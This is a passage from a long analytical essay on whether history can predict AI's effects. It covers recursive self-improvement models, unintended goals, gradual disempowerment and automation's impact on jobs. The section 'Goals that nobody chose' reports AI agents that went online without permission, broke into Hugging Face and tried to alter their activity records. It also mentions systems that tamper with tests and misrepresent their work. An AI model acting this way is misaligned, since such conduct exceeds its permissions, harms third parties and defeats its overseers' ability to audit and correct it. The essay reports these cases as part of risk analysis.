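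Johnson was a politician, while Mansfield had taught history at a university before entering Congress. This case is some evidence against the view that historians are worse at noticing differences, though one case can't show that they are better. The analogy made the stakes look higher to Johnson than they were and pushed him towards war, so we can't assume that people who misuse precedents will expect too little to happen.

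### Historians disagree about AI

Tooze thinks that people usually choose comforting precedents. When they are uncertain, they turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending, which they rarely state. For example, people who compare a political movement with fascism are recalling a force that lost, and those who speak of a nuclear arms race are recalling one that governments managed. He doubts that people would make these comparisons so lightly if the stories ended in disaster, and he notices that they talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima. He accepts that a consoling story can rally allies, but still thinks it misleads.

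Tooze's main example is the comparison between the race to build AI and the Manhattan Project. He rejects it because the bomb was a government project, whereas AI depends on very rich investors, risky debt and elaborate financial engineering. He repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. If cancelling the AI boom would crash it, companies and governments have a reason to continue that officials in the 1940s did not have.

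Tooze criticises the analogy well, because he names a difference and explains what it would change. But speculative finance is new only in comparison with the Manhattan Project. In the 1840s, British investors put enormous sums into railways, and many lost their savings when the boom ended, although speculative finance has not previously paid for something that might be as dangerous as an atomic bomb. Tooze describes the present as *Dr Strangelove* mixed with films about Wall Street greed, so what he finds new is largely a combination of familiar things.

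Tooze seems to regard himself as an exception. In an earlier post, *What times are these?*, he recalls a panel in Berlin where sensible people answered a question about crisis with old promises, including price controls supported by historical examples. He felt like a mad uncle in the attic, crying fire.

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, sees much less that is unusual. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a November talk to intellectual historians, he argues that people have so far adopted AI in a thoroughly normal and even boring way. Hype encourages them to experiment. Early adopters show what the tools can do, and others try them and keep what works. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and its price has fallen. When managers force a tool on their staff, Vinsel counts the managers as the adopters.

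Vinsel is describing how people take up a technology once it exists, so he has not missed a new mechanism here. He has no doubt that AI is useful for historical research. He also says that the biggest uncertainty about a new technology is usually how useful it is, which partly determines how large its effects will be. An AI that could do all mental work might still spread through hype, experiment and imitation. Vinsel's model assumes that people learn from experience and then decide, so it would need changing if AI systems began choosing tools for companies. Otherwise, he and Tooze could both be right, because he is discussing how AI is used and Tooze is discussing how it is financed.

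Finola Finn, a historian at the University of Luxembourg, told a London conference on British history that comparisons between AI and earlier inventions are often misleading. People compare ChatGPT with the calculator and image generators with the camera. Some do this to argue for caution, but in *False Parallels*, Finn (2025) says such comparisons frequently make adopting AI seem normal. She mentions OpenAI's chief technology officer and Microsoft's president among those who have used history to play down the disruption or present it as inevitable. Finn wants historians "of Britain and beyond" to offer more careful comparisons rather than dismiss the habit. These would draw attention to biased systems and concentrated power as well as possible benefits.

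The writer Audrey Watters rejects both the view that AI is a normal technology and the view that it may destroy humanity. Her *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers automated American factories after the Second World War in ways that suited their corporate and military sponsors. She therefore distrusts any story in which technology advances by itself and people get used to it. She also says that AI still doesn't work as advertised and that people who fear it vastly exaggerate what it can do. Noble's history can't support that judgment, because a machine's capability can't be inferred from whose interests shaped it. The judgment is also hard to reconcile with models that can do a professional's full day of programming. Of these four, Watters comes closest to the mistake that critics attribute to history-minded commentators.

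### What historical training might do

Historians may make this mistake more often because they study events whose outcomes they know, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was bound to happen. Menand notes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review for The New Yorker, that Tetlock's experts misremembered the probabilities they had given before an event. Someone who reads about nuclear fission today can follow each step from the neutron to the reactor, and may forget that Szilard nearly gave up. If every break with the past looks natural afterwards, the past will seem to contain few surprises.

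Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a related tendency among professional observers of world politics. Those who were committed to a general law of politics and liked firm explanations were more likely to deny that events could easily have turned out differently. Under one such law, states join forces against any country that threatens to dominate the rest, so people who believe it have reason to think that Hitler was always going to lose. But the finding is about people attached to a theory, and many historians have no such theory.

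Historians of technology have also read many announcements of a new era, including the Triple Revolution committee's warning about automation, and have learned to distrust them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people announce 100 new mechanisms and only 10 are real. A sceptical historian dismisses 8 of the real ones and 85 of the 90 false ones. An enthusiast dismisses 2 of the real ones but believes 60 of the false ones. The historian misses four times as many real mechanisms but makes 13 mistakes in total, compared with the enthusiast's 62. Historians could therefore miss more new mechanisms than other people and still be better forecasters. Whether their scepticism does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

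Other parts of their training should help. Historians learn to explain why something happened in one place at one time, and most of them distrust general laws of history. A good historian who is asked whether AI is like electricity will quickly list the differences. But someone still has to work out which differences affect the outcome, as with life on ancient Mars, and for AI that usually requires knowing how the technology works. A historian could see how a language model differs from a power loom and still not know how it will affect employment. Historical training therefore probably protects people from careless analogies better than it helps them recognise new mechanisms.

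### Can anyone predict new knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that everyone will miss some new mechanisms. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

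Popper defended historians' interest in particular events. His targets were instead thinkers such as Marx, who believed they had found laws by which whole societies develop. He accused them of mistaking a trend for a law. A trend lasts only while the conditions behind it last, and Popper's complaint that the believer in historical laws "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change" is very close to the argument from mechanisms.

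His argument also creates a problem for people who forecast from mechanisms, if the mechanism depends on something undiscovered. When Yudkowsky predicted that a new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, he could not describe the approach, so others had little to check.

But Popper's argument still leaves room for several kinds of prediction. He allowed for conditional ones, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under given conditions. Szilard made one when he worked out what an element would have to do to sustain a chain reaction, and what would follow, years before anyone knew of such an element. People can also estimate how often discoveries occur without knowing what they will be, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which. And if AI systems already contain the mechanism, a forecaster can study it without predicting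 a discovery. The argument is most damaging to people who claim to know the whole path of history in advance.

### Believers in transformation also use history

Several of those people expect AI to transform everything. Fisher and Severini show that believers in transformation reason from the past as much as sceptics do. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people could be surer of a coming "singularity", a point beyond which machines transform human life, than of the process that would produce it. He called the process unpredictable and "not important". This is the opposite of the argument from mechanisms, although ten years later he proposed some causes, including competition to build superintelligent machines first.

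Kurzweil went further. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, so its graph is shaped like an S. But each technology builds on earlier ones, and he argues that all the S-curves together make one exponential curve. He extends this curve back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. His longtime critic Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole curve is the middle of a larger S.

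Both can fit the same data, as a little algebra shows. The usual formula for an S-curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, this is almost the same as the exponential curve K × e^(r(t − m)). In fact the S-curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. When growth has covered 1 percent of the distance to the ceiling, the two curves differ by only 1 percent, which is usually too little to measure. People who want to know which curve they are on have to find out what sets the ceiling, and that is a question about causes.

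Modis has also misjudged ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 percent and rising.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI is mostly about philosophy and history, and that technical knowledge can't settle it. That seems too strong. Engineers can test whether a model does a researcher's job, and economists can measure whether companies then hire fewer researchers. Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they say that the scholars who dismissed such questions share the blame for the poor quality of the debate.

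There is little evidence that historians are especially prone to miss new mechanisms. Their training gives them some reasons to discount novelty, and those who know little about AI may fail to see what is new in it, but Tetlock found them no worse than other experts at political forecasting. People of any profession are especially prone to miss new mechanisms if they are confident in a single precedent or curve and don't ask what caused it. Johnson did this with Munich. Kurzweil, who expects more change than almost anyone, did it when he extended Moore's law past the point where machines would replace the engineers responsible for it.

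## What does AI do that no earlier technology did?

People who expect AI to break with the past usually point to one of three mechanisms. AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. It could pursue goals its makers did not intend. Or it could take over the work that makes ordinary people useful to employers and governments, leaving them with less power over both. Each mechanism resembles something that has happened before, so anyone who calls it new has to explain how it differs.

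### Research that speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its usual form is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the quality of AI algorithms, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that depends on the units. Developers can measure A by how little computation they need to train a model of a given ability. By this measure, algorithms for training models as capable as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, improved about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

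The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by less, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers will improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

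Economists have found φ well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ appears to be below 1 for AI algorithms too. If φ were 0 and hiring stopped, for example, researchers would add the same amount to A each year, an ever smaller percentage of the total. A φ below 1 helps explain why research by humans has not led to an explosion.

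Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to A, so L = kA for some constant k, and

dA/dt = c × k^λ × A^(λ + φ).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × k^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1). If λ + φ is more than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress is faster than exponential. If λ + φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's Moore's law example, faster researchers likewise sped up progress while harder problems slowed it down.

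In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through one case. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares these values with an invented pair that falls below the threshold.

| λ | φ | λ + φ | First four doublings, in months | Tenth doubling |
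|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.5, 5.2, 5.9, 6.8 | About 16 months |
| 1.40 | −0.01 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | About 12 days |

With Chan and colleagues' values, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. With the invented values, the growth rate keeps falling even though the automated workforce keeps growing.

The estimates come from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and are very uncertain. The threshold is met when λ/(1 − φ) exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of this ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. A λ of 1.40 also looks suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Developers were rapidly adding computing power over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed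 to better software may have come from bigger computers. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If the estimated ratio is also too high, progress might not accelerate at all.

### What is new about the loop

Hanson was right that it is familiar for a technology to help improve itself. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, which is the closest precedent for recursive self-improvement in AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people define recursive self-improvement as a technology contributing to its own improvement, which could describe almost any technology in human history.

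The precedent no longer applies once human labour stops limiting the pace. If tools do a fraction s of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is twice as fast when s is a half and ten times as fast when s is nine-tenths. Design software took over some of the chip engineers' work, but better chips never produced more engineers. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. At the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years.

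The AI research workforce would also start out large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher one day. That is enough to match the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once Chan and colleagues allow for error. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems. The new mechanism is the replacement of nearly all human researchers, which would let A determine L, and until that happens AI is strengthening an existing feedback loop.

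AI developers have automated part of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. By then, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

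People still choose what to work on. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

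AI's judgment may be improving as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked models for a better next step. The share of cases in which the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

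### What could stop it

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and better algorithms do not directly supply more of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, account for this by replacing L in the model with research effort, which combines labour and computing power. The result depends on how easily one can substitute for the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ).

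If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing their experiments more carefully, and the threshold is still λ + φ = 1. If σ is below 1, the amount of computing power sets a maximum for research effort. For instance, if σ is 0.5, and labour and computing power have equal weights and start in equal amounts, even unlimited labour would only double the effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

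They estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, looking at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate is 2.58 if what matters is total computing power, and −0.10 if what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

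The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, so neither figure is very reliable. The right conclusion depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a full-sized model. If they can't, better algorithms won't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the computing needed for a given experiment but also lead developers to build larger models that need larger experiments.

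Training time also limits progress, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. AI may speed up only part of the work, so that progress surges and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They add that AI could improve greatly at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, but less at the broader work that the economy needs.

Cunningham and colleagues also reduce the loop to a number that developers could track. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of these three effects multiply to more than 1. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent better.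 To sustain the acceleration, each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

At 9 percent, the three effects multiply to about 0.6. In this model, an acceleration would not sustain itself, but the loop would still eventually make algorithms improve about 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would from growth in staff and computing power alone. In a 2026 note for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

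### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They do not write its goals into it directly. If they reward a system whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests, it might learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Both earn high scores, so the developers can't tell from the scores alone which behaviour the system has learned.

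In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on the newest models it planned to release. Chan and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents. The company had given the agents cybersecurity tests to do separately, but they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues also write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

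These incidents are better evidence of unintended methods than of unintended goals. The agents were assigned a hacking task and may have been pursuing it by forbidden means. That would still be dangerous, but it differs from having an aim that lasts beyond the task. The attempt to alter the records is more worrying, because people rely on those records to find out what went wrong.

Unwanted results of this kind have a long history. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), the economist James Miller cites Soviet factories that had to meet targets for the total weight of nails they produced, so they made a few huge, useless ones. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created to coordinate counterterrorism, gained powers over immigration, cybersecurity and disaster relief. Breeders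 who selected silver foxes for tameness also got foxes with differently shaped skulls, softer ears and altered coats.

The foxes are the closest match to how AI training works, because the breeders chose one visible trait and others came with it. But a fox can't understand the breeder's test or make a plan to pass it. Companies and bureaucracies can do both, and they are made up of people. Volkswagen's engineers designed its cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode, and any of those engineers could have refused or told the regulator. The managers of the nail factories could also see that their nails were useless.

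Training can give an AI system tendencies that nobody chose, as breeding does, and the system can then plan and communicate as an organisation does. But unlike an organisation, it has no people inside who might object. The precedents give good reason to think that powerful AI systems will sometimes do things their makers did not want. They are a poor guide to whether people could correct such a system in time, because reformers who took on companies and bureaucracies had help from insiders and faced opponents who worked no faster than they did.

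### Governments that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever rebels. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper suggests that these systems' dependence on human work, though less visible, may matter more. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have had reasons to educate people and grant them rights.

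If AI did this work better and more cheaply, those reasons would weaken. Companies and governments that insisted on human workers would fall behind rivals that did not. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people could not rely on politics to protect their economic position. In the worst case, people would struggle to afford food and land in a rich economy that did not need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to leave much less.

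The closest precedent is a country that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state. Its government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal without taxing most citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. A long general strike could ruin a government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, but a government that gets only 5 percent from them can wait for the strikers to give up.

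But oil states, like even the most brutal governments of the past, still depend on people. They need them to guard the wells, run the ministries and put down revolts, and these people can refuse. Miller gives an example, although he uses it to warn about mercenaries. In 1802 Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to crush a slave rebellion in what is now Haiti. He had promised that loyal service would help to restore an independent Poland. When they saw that they were fighting people who wanted freedom too, some deserted or joined the rebels. A ruler with automated soldiers would not run that risk, so the comparison with oil states seems to understate the danger.

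The precedent has exceptions. Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and has remained a democracy that taxes its citizens heavily. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, and that order may matter. People in today's democracies would also still have their votes while AI was taking over their work, and could use those votes to secure a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between countries and lobbying by companies would erode such protections. That is plausible, but their argument is qualitative and doesn't establish how strong those pressures would be.

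*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a strong assumption, because the scenarios unfold over decades in which millions of people would be losing influence and might elect governments that restrict AI.

So far there is little to observe. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. No government has yet replaced most of its taxpayers or soldiers with AI.

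### Testing a claim of novelty

Miller thinks people can take such dangers seriously without calling them unprecedented. He lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, and for each he describes cases where something similar has already done serious harm. He cites Hernán Cortés to illustrate the danger that a small but more capable group takes over, since Cortés defeated the far more numerous Aztecs partly by allying with their subjects. His example of the danger of relying on a powerful servant is the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors but also murdered some of them and once auctioned the throne.

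If Miller is right, people who know a lot of history should find these dangers easier to recognise, and Tooze's complaint that people choose comforting precedents doesn't apply to everyone. But Miller chose his cases because they ended badly, and a list of bodyguards who stayed loyal would probably be longer. His catalogue therefore shows that such disasters can happen, but not how often. It also contains no precedent for the research feedback loop, which Miller mentions only in passing as something that could make small errors in an AI's goals worse.

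The blog post that called the premise of a radically different AI "self-sealing", or immune to evidence, also objects that this kind of argument proves too much and has a poor forecasting record. Scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet has added to economic output. If they can't explain past events, the post argues, nobody should expect to deduce the effects of a system that doesn't exist yet.

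The argument about hindsight is a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about AI, but it also counts against arguments from precedent. Anyone who argues from the steam engine has to know why it had the effects it did. If scholars can't settle that, comparing AI to the steam engine is no safer than relying on a long chain of reasoning.

A claim of novelty is open to refutation if it states a testable mechanism. Others checked the Triple Revolution committee's account of unemployment and Pons and Fleischmann's claim of cold fusion, and rejected both within a couple of years. A claim about AI deserves the same treatment if its supporters say what they expect to observe and what would count against it. The claim passes for now if it fits the observations so far.

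The research feedback loop passes this test most clearly, because developers can measure how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort and compare that estimate with the threshold for an explosion. In September 2026 the estimate was rising but still below the threshold, so an explosion is still a prediction even though the loop is real. If the estimate stayed near 9 percent while AI took over more of the research, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

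The evidence partly supports the claim that AI systems can acquire unintended goals. Developers keep finding behaviour that nobody wanted, as we would expect if training can produce it. But the incidents of 2026 don't show that AI systems will hold on to unwanted goals and resist correction. Developers could test this by checking whether the same unwanted aim appears in unrelated tasks and survives further training.

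Gradual disempowerment does not pass this test yet. It implies that as governments depend less on people's taxes and service, they will pay less attention to what people want. Researchers could track both, but nobody has seen AI cause such a change, and it is unclear how far a government's dependence would have to fall before people lost their leverage. The mechanism could still be real. Szilard's chain reaction would have failed the same test in 1934, when he knew what properties the element needed but had not identified one that had them.

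## Does the history of automation show what AI will do to jobs?

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and people have often predicted that this would leave millions permanently unemployed. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and the Triple Revolution committee issued a similar warning in 1964. Unemployment has risen in slumps since then, but it has always come back down. About 5 percent of American workers were unemployed in 1900. By November 2026, machines had taken over most of the work that people did in 1900, yet the workforce was about six times as large and unemployment was 4.0 percent.

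In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) list AI after steam, electricity and computers. They estimate that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

This argument is stronger than most appeals to precedent because the pattern has held through several new mechanisms, from steam engines that replaced muscle to computers that replaced clerks. But each of those machines left a lot of work that only people could do.

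### From farms to offices

Farming is the best-documented case. About 41 percent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, compared with about 2 percent in 2000. Tractors, fertiliser and better seeds let far fewer people grow far more food. Food became cheaper, and since people can eat only so much, households spent a growing share of their income on other things, such as cars, medical care and schooling. The industries that supplied them hired the people farms no longer needed. Much of this work was new. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

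The change was slow enough to happen largely between generations. Farmers' children went to high school and took jobs in town, while many of their parents carried on farming. People who lose a job to a machine in mid-career tend to do worse. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that economists at Goldman Sachs see the same lasting harm from AI layoffs as from 40 years of earlier technology, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest.

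Wages can also lag behind productivity for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. History therefore gives us more reason to expect that people will have jobs than that those jobs will soon pay better.

### Why new work kept appearing

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the pattern by dividing production into tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. In a simple version of their model, businesses spend the same amount on every task. The average wage is then

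w = s × Y/L,

where s is the share of tasks that people do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Workers together receive the fraction s of everything the economy produces, so s is also labour's share of income.

Automation pushes wages in both directions. Machines take over some tasks, so s falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the machines do those tasks more cheaply, so Y/L rises. Businesses can lower their prices and sell more, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines also appear, such as programming after the invention of the computer, and these raise s again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

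Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which people do 60, and that output per worker is $100,000 a year.

| Situation | Tasks people do | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Machines take 6 tasks and do them slightly more cheaply | 54 | $105,000 | $56,700 |
| Machines take 6 tasks and do them much more cheaply | 54 | $120,000 | $64,800 |
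| People then get 6 new tasks, which replace 6 old machine tasks | 60 | $120,000 | $72,000 |

When machines take over 6 of the 60 tasks, the average wage rises only if output per worker rises by more than 11 percent. Automation that raises output only slightly, such as a checkout machine that saves a shop very little, is therefore worse for wages than automation that raises it a lot.

The history of bank tellers shows how much automation's effect on jobs depends on demand. After American banks installed cash machines, the number of tellers in a typical city branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, according to the economist James Bessen. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 percent more of them in cities, and the total number of tellers held up. People who want to reassure workers about AI often cite this history, but they less often mention that the number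 of tellers later fell from about 600,000 to about 350,000, after customers began banking by phone and computer and stopped visiting branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, whereas online banking removed the need for a branch, so the effect of the first technology on jobs did not predict the effect of the second.

The pattern was also weakening before modern AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the four decades after the Second World War, reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) roughly offset displacement (the automation of tasks they already did). In the three decades before their study, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement slowed. Someone who argues from two centuries of automation is averaging over periods in which the balance between the two differed.

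In an earlier paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo ask what might keep the two effects in balance. When machines displace workers, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. Companies then gain less from automating further and more from inventing tasks for workers, who are now cheaper to employ. This tends to restore the balance. But in their model, companies automate every task if machines stay cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

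### Who gets the new tasks?

AI could prevent the last step in this process, in which people get the new tasks. A tractor could not compete with former farm workers for jobs in a car factory or a hospital. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that AI could compete for any job, including the jobs it creates. The argument assumes that there is some number of jobs, that AI will end up with any job it does better than a person, and that AI can do everything better. On these premises, AI ends up with all existing jobs and any new ones it creates.

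theahura also describes how AI could learn a new job. A developer pays enough people to record themselves doing it and trains the next model on the recordings. This suggests that AI could weaken reinstatement even if every new task went to people first. Suppose that one new task appears each year and stays with people for 40 years before machines learn it. People will eventually have 40 such tasks at any time. If machines learn each task after two years, people will have only two, although new tasks are appearing as fast as ever.

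A reader of Transformer argues that the usual historical comparison assumes new industries will absorb the workers who lose their jobs and the gains will spread widely. The reader thinks AI weakens both assumptions, and that the long lag in British wages could recur and become permanent.

theahura expects critics to attack the third premise, that AI can do everything better. It is still a prediction, particularly for physical work, though a less fanciful one each year. The second premise has a more basic flaw. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on a case. Economists call this comparative advantage. The secretary's advantage is that he gives up less valuable work when he types. In the same way, if computing power is limited, companies may save it for the tasks where it is worth most and leave other tasks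 to people, even if AI would do all of them better.

### What happened to the horses

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prizewinner in economics, suggested that people might lose their role in production as horses had. Between 1840 and 1900, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold, to more than 21 million. The spread of railways increased the work for horses, because passengers and freight still needed them to get to and from the station. But by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in 1900 would have expected horses to remain in demand after the next invention too.

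After the tractor arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, the ones where they compared least badly with an engine. But the value of that work fell below the cost of feeding and stabling them, so farmers stopped breeding horses and sold many for slaughter. Comparative advantage ensures that workers have something worth trading, but the price may be too low to cover their upkeep.

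A small example shows how this could happen to people. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or give 100 lessons in a day, while a person can write one report or give five lessons. The AI is better at both. But each lesson costs the AI ten reports that it could have written, and costs the person only a fifth of a report, so the person should teach. Customers will not pay the person more for five lessons than the AI would charge for them. If running the AI costs r dollars a day, the person can therefore earn at most

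r × 5/100

dollars a day. Suppose that food and shelter cost $15 a day.

| Daily cost of running the AI | Most a person can earn in a day | Can the person live on it? |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $200 | Yes |
| $400 | $20 | Barely |
| $20 | $1 | No |

In the last row, the person still has work to do, because a school saves money by paying them 90 cents for five lessons that would cost $1 from the AI. But the person's wage has collapsed because computing became cheap, not because their skills declined. Comparative advantage is therefore more reassuring while computing is scarce.

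AI might also make food and shelter so cheap that someone could live on $1 a day. That depends on the supply of resources such as land and energy, which AI cannot increase so easily and which companies would also want for data centres. Horses faced similar competition for land. In the 1910s farmers used roughly a quarter of American cropland to feed them, and once tractors could do their work, the same land was worth more growing food for sale.

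Leontief's comparison of workers to horses also fails because people, unlike horses, own houses, shares and pensions. Many would therefore gain if more of the economy's income went to the owners of machines. But the poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5 percent of American household wealth. Assets would also protect people's income but not their jobs, and the forecast is about jobs.

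People can also vote to tax the owners of AI or to pay people to do useful work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. Such a programme could keep employment high even if companies no longer needed many workers. But the pattern would then survive because of politics, and we can't predict how people will vote from the history of tractors and looms.

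Finally, consumers sometimes want a human being to do the work. theahura compares this to tourists buying handmade carvings and calls it a rounding error in the world economy. That may be true of spending today, but the history of farming gives a reason to doubt it will last. When food became cheap, people spent more of their money on things that were still expensive. If AI makes most goods cheap, people with money may spend much more of it on live performers, teachers and carers. By contrast, customers insisted on horses only at the races and in a few other places, where horses still work.

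### The labour market in late 2026

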